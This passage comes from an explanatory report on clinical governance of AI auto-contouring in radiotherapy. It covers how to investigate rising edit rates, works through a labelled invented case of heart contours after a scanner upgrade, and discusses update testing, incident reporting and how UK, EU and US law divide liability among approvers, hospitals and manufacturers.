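1. Confirm the data. Staff check that the script compared the right pair of contours, that nobody renamed the structure and that the software version is the expected one.
2. Look at the cases. They open the scans behind the alarm and note where the edits are, who made them and which scanner produced the images.
3. Rerun the test library on the current software and, if there has been an update, on the earlier version too.
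4. Compare recent scans with earlier ones, sorting them by scanner, scan protocol and type of patient.
5. Ask a colleague to outline the organ from scratch on a sample of recent and earlier scans, without seeing the existing contours.

Each cause tends to leave a different pattern:

| Cause | Edits in current patients | Library rerun | Blind re-contouring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Change on the day of an update, on every scanner | Differs from the saved contours | Automatic contours have become more or less accurate |
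| Inputs | Change for one scanner, protocol or patient group | Same as before | Automatic contours are less accurate in that group |
| Guideline | Same correction in almost every patient | Same as before | Automatic contours fit the old definition but not the new one |
| Users | Change with the person reviewing, or gradually across the team | Same as before | Automatic contours are as accurate as before |

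Two causes can also combine. In Eindhoven, van Acht and colleagues attributed the humerus problem to a new model and a new CT scanner together. To detect such a combination, staff have to run both software versions on both old and new scans, because errors may appear only when the new version processes the new scans.

### An invented case: heart contours after a scanner upgrade

CT reconstruction is the calculation that turns X-ray measurements into an image. The Royal College of Radiologists warns that departments may install scanner software that uses a new reconstruction method without considering its effect on auto-contouring, although they would probably test the images from a new scanner.

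Suppose this happens in the lung cancer department from the earlier examples, where the added path length for the heart averages 40 cm with a standard deviation of 10 cm. An engineer upgrades scanner 2 on 2 June, and three weeks later the CUSUM chart for the heart signals an increase. The script and structure names are correct, and the contouring software is still version 4.2. Twelve patients have had scans since the upgrade. The seven from scanner 2 needed an average of 58 cm of new outline, compared with 41 cm for the five from scanner 1, and this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Several people edited the contours, mostly at the bottom of the heart. The library rerun matches the saved contours, which rules out a change in the contouring software.

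Scanner 2 still has the raw measurements for six of its seven patients, so a radiographer reconstructs each scan with the old and new methods. The tool ends the heart contour three slices too early in five of the six patients on the new images, but ends it correctly in all six on the old images. Since the patients and the contouring software are the same, the reconstruction must be the cause.

An oncologist then outlines the heart in all seven patients without seeing the earlier contours. Six of the approved contours match the new ones to within the usual variation between observers. An increase in editing had revealed the problem, but in the seventh patient the reviewer had approved the short contour unchanged, and the error had reached a treatment plan.

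Going back to an earlier version of the contouring software is unlikely to help, because the software has not changed. The department stops using the tool for hearts on the new images and, where possible, makes a second set of images with the old method to use for contouring. A physicist also checks the Hounsfield units on the upgraded scanner, because the dose calculation depends on them.

### Choosing a response and deciding when to resume

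In its 2026 guidance on monitoring, the Royal College of Radiologists gives closer monitoring, extra sampling and temporary suspension as possible responses to falling performance. It asks each department to set its own thresholds and name the people responsible, so there is no standard rule on who may suspend a tool. A department could divide the authority like this:

| Response | When it fits | Who may order it | Evidence for lifting it |
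|---|---|---|---|
| Warn users | Reviewers can easily see and correct the error | Monitoring lead | Fix confirmed on the cases that failed |
| Add a second review | Error is easy to miss, or its cause is unknown | Lead physicist or lead oncologist for that cancer | Blind sample shows that ordinary review is enough |
| Narrow the scope of use | Failures affect one organ, scanner or patient group | Either of these leads, with later confirmation by the commissioning team | New local tests passed for that organ or group |
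| Return to the earlier version | Problem began with an update | Head of physics, with IT and the supplier | Corrected version passes the full retest |
| Suspend the tool | Serious harm is possible and review may not prevent it | Any senior clinician or physicist on duty | Cause found, fix tested, affected patients identified, clinical director agrees |

More people should have the power to stop the tool than to restart it, because an unnecessary pause usually does less harm than a late one. But if the tool saves 30 minutes per patient, suspending it adds ten hours of staff work a week in a department that sees 20 new patients a week, and treatment could start late if nobody is available to do that work.

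Narrowing a tool's scope often keeps most of its benefit. In a hypothetical case from the college, an AI tool moves urgent head scans up the radiologist's list but is not approved for children, and the report on a child's brain haemorrhage is delayed by several hours. The department keeps the tool for adults and sends every child's head scan to the top of the list.

A temporary pause can also be limited to the affected scans. *Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology* (Venugopal, Khubchandani and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from one scanner, using a measure of how far the AI tool's outputs had moved from their baseline. After a software update in week 6, the measure crossed its threshold in week 7. Staff investigated and paused the tool in week 8 while they corrected the image preparation step. They then retested and reinstated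 it, and the measure was back to normal in week 10.

A department can return to an earlier version only if the supplier still supports it and it works with the department's other systems. Staff should rerun the library after reinstalling that version. If the scanner or protocol has changed since the department last used it, they also need to test it on recent scans.

As at commissioning, a run of good cases can show that a common fault is gone, but it is weak evidence that a rare fault is gone. After a rare but serious failure, staff therefore need to know the cause and rerun the failed cases on the corrected software before resuming use.

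### Patients who already have a plan

An alarm caused by more editing doesn't always require the department to recheck earlier patients, since the reviewers may have corrected every error. The department has to recheck them if a blind sample finds uncorrected errors, or if the fault arose after the review, for example when software added a margin to an approved contour. It also has to do so when editing has fallen without a good explanation. The college's guidance has no rule for when to recheck earlier patients, so the department should write its own in advance.

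One fault can affect several patients. Between December 2025 and March 2026, 80 of the events reported to the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) involved more than one patient. The largest involved 19 patients, and the 80 events together accounted for 238 reports. As far as anyone can tell, most of these events had nothing to do with AI, but a contouring model uses the same software for every patient, so its faults can easily recur.

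Staff can use the archived files to list patients by software version, scanner and date. The list should start from the last date the tool was known to work properly, which may be weeks before the alarm. Patients with a session that day or the next come first. Stereotactic treatment is especially urgent because a course may have only three sessions, which leaves little chance to correct the dose. For patients who haven't started treatment, staff can correct the plan before any harm occurs.

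For each patient, someone corrects the contour, places it on the approved plan and recalculates the organ's dose. In the invented case, the seventh patient has had 10 of 30 sessions. The planned mean heart dose was 18 Gy, but with the missing slices included it is 21 Gy, above the department's limit of 20 Gy. The heart receives 0.7 Gy per session, so it has already received 7 Gy. To stay within the limit, a new plan must give the heart no more than 13 Gy over the remaining 20 sessions, or 0.65 Gy each. If the corrected dose had been 19 Gy, the department could have recorded the error and continued with the original plan.

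Patients who have finished treatment may also need a review if the error could have caused significant harm. The oncologist may arrange closer follow-up, and an accurate dose record matters if the patient ever needs radiotherapy to the same area again.

### Testing an update before it goes live

The Royal College of Radiologists compares a retrained contouring model with an updated treatment planning system. It should have a new version number, and staff should evaluate it before clinical use in proportion to what has changed. A department could use these minimum tests:

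| Change | Minimum test |
|---|---|
| Security fix or new screen layout | Rerun a few library scans; check that contours reach the planning software |
| New server, graphics processor or software library | Rerun the whole library; investigate anything beyond rounding differences |
| New smoothing rule or local setting | Rerun the whole library; inspect the affected organs and their neighbours |
| Retrained model | Rerun the whole library for every organ; add recent scans, difficult cases and dose comparisons where contours changed |
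| New organ, type of scan or patient group | Commission it as a new use, with at least 20 local cases per protocol |

Testing of a retrained model can start from the supplier's description of the change, but it should cover every organ the department uses the model for, because the MD Anderson upgrade produced unexpected results.

Comparing the new contours with the old ones keeps the work manageable because it needs no reference contours. If a library has 20 patients with 30 organs each, and the update leaves 540 of the 600 contours unchanged, staff can concentrate on the other 60. They can use reference contours and clinicians' judgement to decide which version is better, and should examine the largest changes individually.

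The update should run on a test system first, while the clinical system stays on the old version. After go-live, the college suggests discussing poor contours at peer-review meetings, especially when a model is new or updated. Training should also cover new errors, because reviewers may still be looking for the old version's mistakes.

### Updates the hospital cannot delay

If a supplier runs the software on its own servers, it may be able to update it at every hospital at once. A department should settle in the contract how much notice it will get, whether it can test the new version early, and how long the old one will remain available. The college's list of questions for suppliers also covers how they manage and communicate updates, whether they retest the software's performance afterwards, and whether they help hospitals retest it locally.

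If the hospital can't delay an update, staff should rerun the library as soon as the new version is available, ideally before it processes the next patient's scan. Until they have assessed the results, they can contour by hand or add a second review. The choice depends on the organ, since a second reviewer might miss a small error in an optic nerve contour but would probably notice that a kidney hadn't been contoured.

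Suppliers may make some software changes without notice. A script can read the version number in each structure file and alert staff when it changes. It can also send two or three library scans to the supplier every morning and compare the new contours with saved ones. A few scans are enough to detect most general changes, but detecting a change that affects only unusual anatomy requires the whole library.

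### The US predetermined change control plan

In the United States, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve certain future updates in advance. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the manufacturer describes in a plan the changes it intends to make, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and what effects they could have. The FDA reviews the plan along with the product. The manufacturer then needs no new application for each change the plan covers, though other modifications may still require one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

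In March 2026, the FDA (2026) cleared Contour ProtégéAI+, an auto-contouring product from MIM Software, together with such a plan. MIM can add CT and MRI models, retrain existing ones and introduce models for cone-beam CT from certain treatment machines. To be included in an update, a retrained organ has to pass at least two of three tests:

| Test | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Average distance between surfaces | Below 3 mm, and statistically no worse than the latest released model within a set margin |
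| Dice | Above a threshold based on the product's earlier results, and no worse than the latest released model within a set margin |
| User rating | Average of at least 3 out of 5, where 3 means that minor edits take less time than starting from scratch |

The Dice threshold for organs new to the product is 0.5 for small organs, 0.65 for medium ones and 0.8 for large ones. MIM also has to check the total added path length of each model and compare results between groups, such as patients of different ages and images from different scanners.

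These tests can show that an update is acceptable on average, but an organ's contour can pass and still need considerable correction. In the March release, users rated the contour of the optic chiasm, where the optic nerves cross, only 2.6 on average, but it qualified because it passed both shape tests. The updated rectum contour in Tokyo often ended too early, but it would probably have passed the shape tests too.

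The hospital still has to test the update on its own scans and against its own organ definitions. All 189 test images for the March release came from the United States, and the new male pelvis model performed slightly worse on images from GE and Philips scanners and on images with contrast. MIM has promised to tell customers when an update is available and to send release notes, so they can decide whether to install it. The product can run locally or in the cloud, and it is unclear whether cloud customers have the same choice.

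Hospitals should expect updates even from products without a plan. In April 2026, the FDA (2026) cleared a version of Siemens's AI-Rad Companion Organs RT, the product tested in Tokyo, with no such plan. Siemens needs a new clearance for changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, but can make smaller changes without one.

### Reporting an incident

A UK department should record an AI incident in the hospital's own reporting system and tell the supplier. The Royal College of Radiologists also asks departments to report adverse incidents to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) through its Yellow Card scheme, whether or not the supplier is involved. The college's definition of an adverse incident includes events that almost injured someone and events that affected treatment. A reviewer who catches a missing section of the spinal cord contour just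 before treatment may have found a reportable incident, even if the patient is unharmed.

The report should include the software version, device identifier, error logs and what the reviewer saw. Staff should save the original scan and contour before anyone corrects or reprocesses them, so that the supplier can try to reproduce the fault. The college suggests asking whether the supplier collects incident reports from all its customers and shares them, because a failure that looks isolated at one hospital may have happened at others.

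Radiotherapy also has its own reporting routes. In the UK, departments report serious radiation incidents to the enforcing authority under the radiation regulations, and UKHSA collects reports of less serious events and near misses for national analysis. Reports sent through the NHS's patient safety service reach UKHSA only if staff add the code TSRT9. In the United States, departments can report to the Radiation Oncology Incident Learning System (RO-ILS), which the professional bodies ASTRO and AAPM run together.

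### What the databases contain

Public records contain few identifiable AI incidents in radiotherapy. The clearest is a recall of RayStation, a treatment planning system with built-in auto-contouring. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall RayStation* (2023) describes a software bug that produced incorrect results when users applied certain geometric functions, such as expanding a contour or combining it with another structure, directly to a deep learning contour. A clinician could have approved a correct organ contour and then judged the plan on a faulty structure made from it. The FDA warned that this could lead someone to approve an inappropriate plan, but its notice mentions no injuries.

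The manufacturer, RaySearch, emailed affected customers on 22 January 2021, telling them to convert the contours to another format before using those functions. It later fixed the bug. The recall covered five systems in the United States. The FDA did not post it in the public database until 29 June 2023, so a department that relied on the database would have learned of the problem more than two years after the email. Departments need someone who reads suppliers' safety notices as they arrive and has the authority to act on them.

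The recall is also easy to miss in a search because the FDA files it under treatment planning systems, while stand-alone contouring products have a separate category. An undated copy of that category's page in the FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* database lists clearances but no recalls or adverse events. The absence of recalls and adverse events is weak evidence of safety, since a contouring fault can appear under another category and a corrected error may never be reported to the FDA.

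Radiotherapy's own incident reporting systems are not much more informative about AI. UKHSA's code for outlining events doesn't show whether a person or software drew the contour. In one case study on ASTRO's *RO-ILS Education* page, staff using automatic image registration aligned a patient to the wrong vertebra, but such software does not necessarily use AI. None of the themed reports listed on that page is devoted to AI.

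Coverage of incident reporting systems varies between countries. All NHS radiotherapy providers subscribe to the national system, according to UKHSA's *Safer radiotherapy biennial RTE analysis and learning report 8*. *Here we go again* (Miller, 2025) reports that RO-ILS has enrolled just over a third of US facilities. Both systems are voluntary, and enrolled departments don't necessarily report every event. Staff may not report an event because they fear blame, lack time or regard a corrected contour as routine work.

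These databases therefore can't provide a failure rate for AI tools. They include only some of the errors that people notice, and they don't record how many contours the software drew. A national database might never have included the oesophagus fault that the Imperial audit found, because staff had already corrected the contours. UKHSA's *Biennial radiotherapy event data analysis and learning report number 9* asks NHS providers to code events at every level of severity and consider all the contributing factors. If providers also recorded the product, the software version and whether the software drew the original contour, analysts could find the same fault in several hospitals.

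## Who is responsible for an approved output

When a wrong contour reaches a treatment plan, the clinician who approved it is the obvious person to answer for it, but others may also have failed in their duties. Other people probably chose the software, tested it, scheduled the review and wrote the latest update.

### Five kinds of responsibility

Clinical responsibility concerns the individual patient, and whoever approves a contour decides that it is good enough for planning that patient's treatment. Professional responsibility concerns the clinician's own conduct, such as working within their competence, and a professional regulator can act on a breach even if no patient was harmed. The hospital has organisational responsibility for choosing a suitable tool, commissioning it, training staff and giving them enough time. The manufacturer is responsible for the product's design and the information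 supplied with it, and for monitoring its performance across all customers.

Legal liability, meaning having to compensate a patient, is narrower than responsibility. In a negligence claim, the patient has to prove that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused harm. A clinician can therefore be responsible for a contour without being liable for it. For example, an oncologist who examined every slice but missed a subtle error is responsible for approving the wrong contour but may not have been negligent.

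### Who decides, checks and answers

A UK department could divide the duties like this:

| Stage | Who decides | Who checks | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Hospital management, advised by oncologists, physicists and IT staff | Clinical safety and information governance staff | Hospital for the choice and the contract; manufacturer for its claims about the product |
| Commissioning | Multidisciplinary team, which sets the scope of use | A physicist and an oncologist who did not run the tests | Head of physics and lead oncologist, on the hospital's behalf |
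| Case approval | Oncologist or authorised delegate | Peer reviewer and the physicist who checks the plan | Approver for the contour; hospital for training and review time |
| Monitoring | Named monitoring lead | Clinical director, through regular reports | Hospital for local results; manufacturer for results across all customers |
| Update | Commissioning team, unless the manufacturer controls installation | Physicist who reruns the test library | Manufacturer for the change and for giving notice; hospital for continuing to use the tool |

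Case approval needs the most careful wording because the Royal College of Radiologists' auto-contouring guidance describes it in two ways. In several places, the guidance states that whoever approves a contour is ultimately responsible for its use, and that local procedures can delegate this role to a radiographer or dosimetrist. Elsewhere, it states that clinical staff approve the contours but the clinical oncologist takes ultimate responsibility. *Implementing AI in Radiotherapy* (2026), a study of health professionals, describes a service that works in the second way: radiographers, dosimetrists and clinical scientists outline the organs at risk, and the oncologist evaluates and approves every contour. A department could reconcile the two versions by making delegates responsible for the organ contours they approve, and the oncologist responsible for the targets and the plan as a whole.

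An Italian national study, published in *Physica Medica* in August 2026, looked at how radiotherapy departments use AI and automation. According to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, it found that a lack of technology was not always the main obstacle, and that departments with the equipment could still struggle to organise responsibilities within the team, fit the tools into daily work and control their quality. The newspaper gives no figures, so its account can't show how common these problems are.

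### One short heart contour

The hypothetical scanner upgrade is an example of how duties are divided. A reviewer approved a heart contour that ended three slices too early, and the patient received 10 of 30 treatment sessions on a plan that understated the heart dose by 3 Gy.

The approver is responsible for the decision to approve. The missing slices were visible, and the approver would probably have noticed them by checking the lower end from the side. An investigator would want to know whether the approver did this, had training on this type of error and had time for the review.

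The hospital made the earlier mistake when it let an engineer change the image reconstruction without rerunning the contouring tool on the new images. The college asks for a new evaluation after any change in the imaging system. If nobody had the job of telling the contouring team about scanner upgrades, blaming the approver would not fix the cause.

The contouring manufacturer's responsibility depends on its instructions. If they limited the tool to certain reconstruction methods, the hospital used it outside those limits. If they allowed any planning CT, the manufacturer has a fault to investigate. The scanner company may also be partly responsible if it described the upgrade as routine and didn't mention that the images would change.

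### Clinicians and hospitals in the UK

The college's guidance is professional advice, but the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017, known as IR(ME)R, are law. They give duties to the employer, usually an NHS trust, which must provide written procedures and trained staff; to practitioners, who justify each patient's exposure to radiation; and to operators, who carry out practical tasks. The college states that auto-contouring leaves these roles unchanged. Software can't hold any of them, so the employer's procedures must still show who is entitled to approve each kind of contour.

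The software register described earlier, which an amendment to IR(ME)R introduced in October 2024, only has to show the current version of each product. If a patient treated in 2026 makes a claim in 2032, the hospital will need to know which version drew the contour, and the register may no longer show it. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, therefore advises NHS organisations in its *guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues* to keep records of which tools and versions they were using at any given time.

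It also recommends documenting the reasons for following or overriding an AI output. Writing a reason for each of 30 accepted contours would take time away from checking them. The override record described earlier seems a sensible compromise because it requires a reason only for each significant edit. Such records can also be used against the hospital. A log showing that someone approved 30 organs in 40 seconds would be strong evidence of an inadequate review.

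### When manufacturers' surveillance duties began

Manufacturers have to monitor their products after sale, and strengthened British rules on this came into force on 16 June 2025. *The Medical Devices (Post-market Surveillance Requirements) (Amendment) (Great Britain) Regulations 2024* specifies that the rules take effect six months after ministers make them. Ministers made them on 16 December 2024, according to UK Parliament's record of the regulations (2024). BSI's *Great Britain's Updated Post-Market Surveillance Requirements Now in Force* also gives the June date. The Royal College of Radiologists incorrectly dates the rules to 1 October 2024, possibly because the IR(ME)R amendment took effect that day.

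The difference matters because the new rules apply to devices that manufacturers put on the market or into service from the start date. A hospital that installed a contouring product in early 2025 should ask the supplier whether the version it now uses is covered.

Each manufacturer needs a surveillance plan that covers incidents, complaints, user feedback and similar products, and sets thresholds for reassessing risks. It must act as soon as possible on any risk it finds that compromises safety or performance. It must report a serious incident to the government within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death or an unanticipated serious deterioration in someone's health, and 2 days for a serious threat to public health. If the manufacturer corrects a product already in use in order to prevent a serious incident, it must take all reasonable steps to send users a safety notice.

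A near miss can count as a serious incident if it might have led to death or serious harm, as in the hospital's own reporting. The definition of an incident also covers poor design and inadequate information, so a display that makes missing slices hard to see could count. But the manufacturer's time limit for reporting starts only when the manufacturer becomes aware of the incident, which usually depends on the hospital reporting it to them.

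### Questions for the supplier

The college's 2026 monitoring guidance includes a checklist of questions for suppliers. These are the most useful for dividing responsibility:

| Question | What the department can do with the answer |
|---|---|
| Where in the UK have you tested the product since its release, and on what data? | Judge how closely the test patients resemble its own |
| Can we see your surveillance plan, or a summary? | Find out which problems the supplier looks for and which it leaves to hospitals |
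| Can we see your clinical safety case or hazard log? | Add the supplier's known hazards to the local risk assessment |
| Do you retest when new scanners or image-processing software appear? | Decide how much to test after its own scanner upgrades |
| Does performance differ by sex, age or ethnicity? | Identify groups that need extra local cases |
| If one company supplies the model and another the platform, who monitors what? | Know whom to contact, and find duties that neither company has accepted |

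The hazard log comes from DCB0129, an NHS clinical risk standard for makers of health IT systems. A companion standard, DCB0160, applies to the organisations that use them. The college stresses that asking these questions doesn't transfer the manufacturer's legal duties to the hospital. The answers are most useful before purchase, when the hospital can still write them into the contract or choose another product.

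### How an English court might approach a claim

Courts have decided few cases about healthcare AI, so the best guide is a statement published in July 2026 by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts. It explains how the existing law of England and Wales could apply to harm from AI. Courts don't have to follow it, as Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) points out.

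The law firm Clyde & Co applies the statement to medicine in *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026). AI has no legal personality, so a patient can't sue the software. Clinicians remain subject to the Bolam test, under which they are not negligent if a responsible body of professional opinion supports what they did. The later Bolitho case requires that opinion to withstand logical analysis. A court would hear expert evidence on what a reasonable professional would have done when performing the same task in the same situation. For the short heart contour, that evidence would probably include the college's advice to check every slice in three planes. A clinician who doesn't understand a tool's limits will find it harder to show reasonable care.

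An NHS trust also owes patients a duty of care that it can't delegate. Clyde & Co concludes that a trust is unlikely to escape liability by arguing that the tool was defective, though it may be able to recover money from the developer afterwards. NHS Resolution expects claims to target the treating organisation far more often than the manufacturer. Its indemnity schemes cover care that involves AI, including when staff used a tool without approval, but they don't pay to defend criminal charges of gross negligence.

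Proving that the error caused harm may be harder than proving the error. Suppose nobody had noticed the short heart contour and the patient had received a mean heart dose of 21 Gy instead of 18 Gy. If each gray adds 7% of the baseline risk of heart disease, the patient's risk would be 2.47 times the baseline instead of 2.26. If the patient later developed heart disease, the chance that the extra 3 Gy was responsible would be about one in twelve, well below the "more likely than not" standard that courts normally apply. The taskforce sees no reason in principle why a court couldn't instead ask whether the AI error materially contributed to the damage, but it is uncertain whether that argument would succeed.

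A patient's claim against the clinician could also fail if the clinician relied on the tool reasonably and the output was still wrong. The patient could instead sue the manufacturer under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which doesn't require proof of carelessness. However, the Act was written for physical goods and may not cover stand-alone software. It might cover contouring software built into a scanner or treatment machine but not the same model sold separately. NHS Resolution adds that product liability law may not cover delayed harm, a particular problem in radiotherapy because some side effects appear years after treatment.

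### Duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act distinguishes the provider of a system, usually its manufacturer, from the deployer, here the hospital. The Act classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs independent assessment under EU device law, as contouring software normally does. The provider must manage risks throughout the product's life, use suitable training data, keep technical documentation, design the system so that people can oversee it, and monitor it after sale.

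Article 26 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the hospital to follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The hospital must make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it may present a risk, and inform the provider. It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, which is far too short for investigating late effects of radiation. A hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system, for instance by retraining the model, can also take on the provider's duties.

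These duties do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). In its original proposal, the European Commission reserved the later date for AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices. August 2028 is therefore the likely date for contouring software, but hospitals should confirm it in the final text. Meanwhile, the EU's existing medical device rules apply, including manufacturers' duties to monitor products and report incidents.

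The rules on compensation are changing sooner, as EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a revised Product Liability Directive. Medical Protection's *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) explains that the directive expressly treats software, including stand-alone AI, as a product. Manufacturers can be liable for unsafe updates and can't exclude their liability by contract. A court may presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if this is at least probable and technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove. Medical Protection expects the directive to apply in Northern Ireland too, which would give patients there a route to compensation that patients in London lack.

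### The position in the United States

The FDA regulates manufacturers and their devices but not how doctors practise medicine. It clears contouring tools on the assumption that a clinician will check the output. For example, the indications for use of MIM's Contour ProtégéAI require users to review the results with suitable software and edit them if necessary. The decision about an individual patient therefore stays with the clinician.

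Federal rules on medical device reporting require hospitals to tell both the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days when a device may have caused a death. Hospitals have the same deadline to tell the manufacturer when a device may have caused a serious injury, but they don't have to report a malfunction that hurt nobody. Manufacturers also have to report malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again, normally within 30 days. If reviewers always correct a contouring fault, the FDA may therefore never learn of it unless a hospital reports it voluntarily.

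The American College of Radiology now has a practice parameter on AI, but the college states in the standard preamble to its parameters that they are not intended to establish a legal standard of care. Negligence and product liability are mostly matters of state law, and states can still differ on whether stand-alone software counts as a product. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed a patient injured by a device cleared through the 510(k) route to sue its maker, so 510(k) clearance is not a general defence for the manufacturer.

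### The case for holding the approver responsible

The approver can see the contour and the patient's anatomy, knows why the patient needs treatment, and can stop a mistake before planning begins. No manufacturer has all that information. A named approver also reduces the risk that everyone relies on someone else. In the UK stereotactic lung case described at the start, several people had doubts about an oversized target, but none made sure the team resolved them.

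Contours are also easier to check than many other AI outputs. An oncologist can see that a heart contour stops above the bottom of the heart without knowing how the network works, just as they can check a trainee's contour without knowing what the trainee was thinking. A synthetic CT is harder to check because the reviewer may have no real CT for comparison, and so is a predicted dose that meets every goal but could have been lower.

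If approvers had no responsibility for errors, they would have less reason to look for them or to refuse an unsafe workload. However, the effect of reminding approvers that they are accountable is untested.

### What approvers cannot control

Medical Protection, which indemnifies doctors, argues that clinicians could become a "liability sink", absorbing the blame for systems they don't control. A doctor may face a negligence claim for rejecting a correct output or following a wrong one. Medical Protection has a financial interest in moving liability to manufacturers, and its two case studies are hypothetical. Most NHS hospital doctors are unlikely to pay damages themselves because claims go to the trust, but they can still face professional investigation. Doctors in private practice need their own cover.

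The argument about opaque software is fairly weak for organs clearly visible on the scan, but much stronger for hidden updates. A reviewer learns where a tool tends to fail and looks harder there. That experience becomes misleading if an update moves the errors without warning, as one did with rectum contours in Tokyo. In its January 2026 position paper, the Royal College of Radiologists reports that members worry about unannounced or poorly explained updates. It wants vendors to tell clinicians about every update and the medicines regulator, the MHRA, to review significant changes.

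Lack of time is an equally serious objection. In Utrecht, checking three structures near the target took an estimated 90 to 120 seconds even when nothing needed correction. At that pace, 24 organs would take 12 to 16 minutes, and an oncologist with five minutes could properly check fewer than half of them. The college calls protected review time essential and wants it in clinicians' job plans. If a hospital doesn't provide it, the approver should refuse to sign or report the problem, but a junior doctor with patients waiting may find either very difficult.

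It is fair to hold approvers responsible for errors that a trained person could have seen in the time available. The hospital should be responsible for approvers' training, the time they have to check outputs and the decision to keep using the tool. The manufacturer should be responsible for defects and for changes it didn't disclose.

### Proposals for sharing liability

The college's January 2026 paper lists three liability models that others have proposed. It does not choose one, and instead calls for a national deliberation involving industry, regulators, hospitals, clinicians, patients and civil society. Medical Protection wants a fourth model, strict liability, under which a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless.

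| Proposal | Who would pay | Difficulty for auto-contouring |
|---|---|---|
| Joint liability of manufacturer and hospital | Both | Someone still has to divide the cost |
| Joint liability of manufacturer and government | Manufacturer and taxpayers | Hospitals have less financial reason to test and monitor well |
| Manufacturer alone, for autonomous tools | Manufacturer | Does not apply while a clinician approves each contour |
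| Strict liability for defective AI | Manufacturer or others in the supply chain | The patient has to show that the software was defective |

Strict liability would help most with faults such as the RayStation bug, where the software processed a correct contour wrongly. It would be less useful for rare contouring failures, because a manufacturer could argue that a tool which fails on one patient in a hundred is not defective if it was sold on the understanding that a clinician would check every contour. The court would then still have to consider the quality of the review.

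The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which advises the UK government, recommended dividing responsibilities more clearly among manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators. Its members had already agreed that uncertainty about liability was a significant barrier to adoption, according to the National AI Commission minutes. Under the recommendations, summarised in HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, contracts would set out the risk controls that the manufacturer and the hospital had each promised. The commission hopes this will stop frontline staff from carrying the whole burden after a tool goes live. It also recommended fines for manufacturers that break the law, more regular performance reports and work to ensure that patients can obtain redress after substandard care.

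These recommendations do not create new duties. The MHRA published them on 10 September 2026 and said a cross-government response would follow. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, is separately reviewing whether product liability law should cover software. Until the law changes, hospitals have to rely largely on their contracts. NHS Resolution advises them to require manufacturers to hold enough indemnity cover and to agree in advance how the hospital can recover its costs after a claim. Without such terms, a hospital may have to pay for a fault it had no way to detect or correct.
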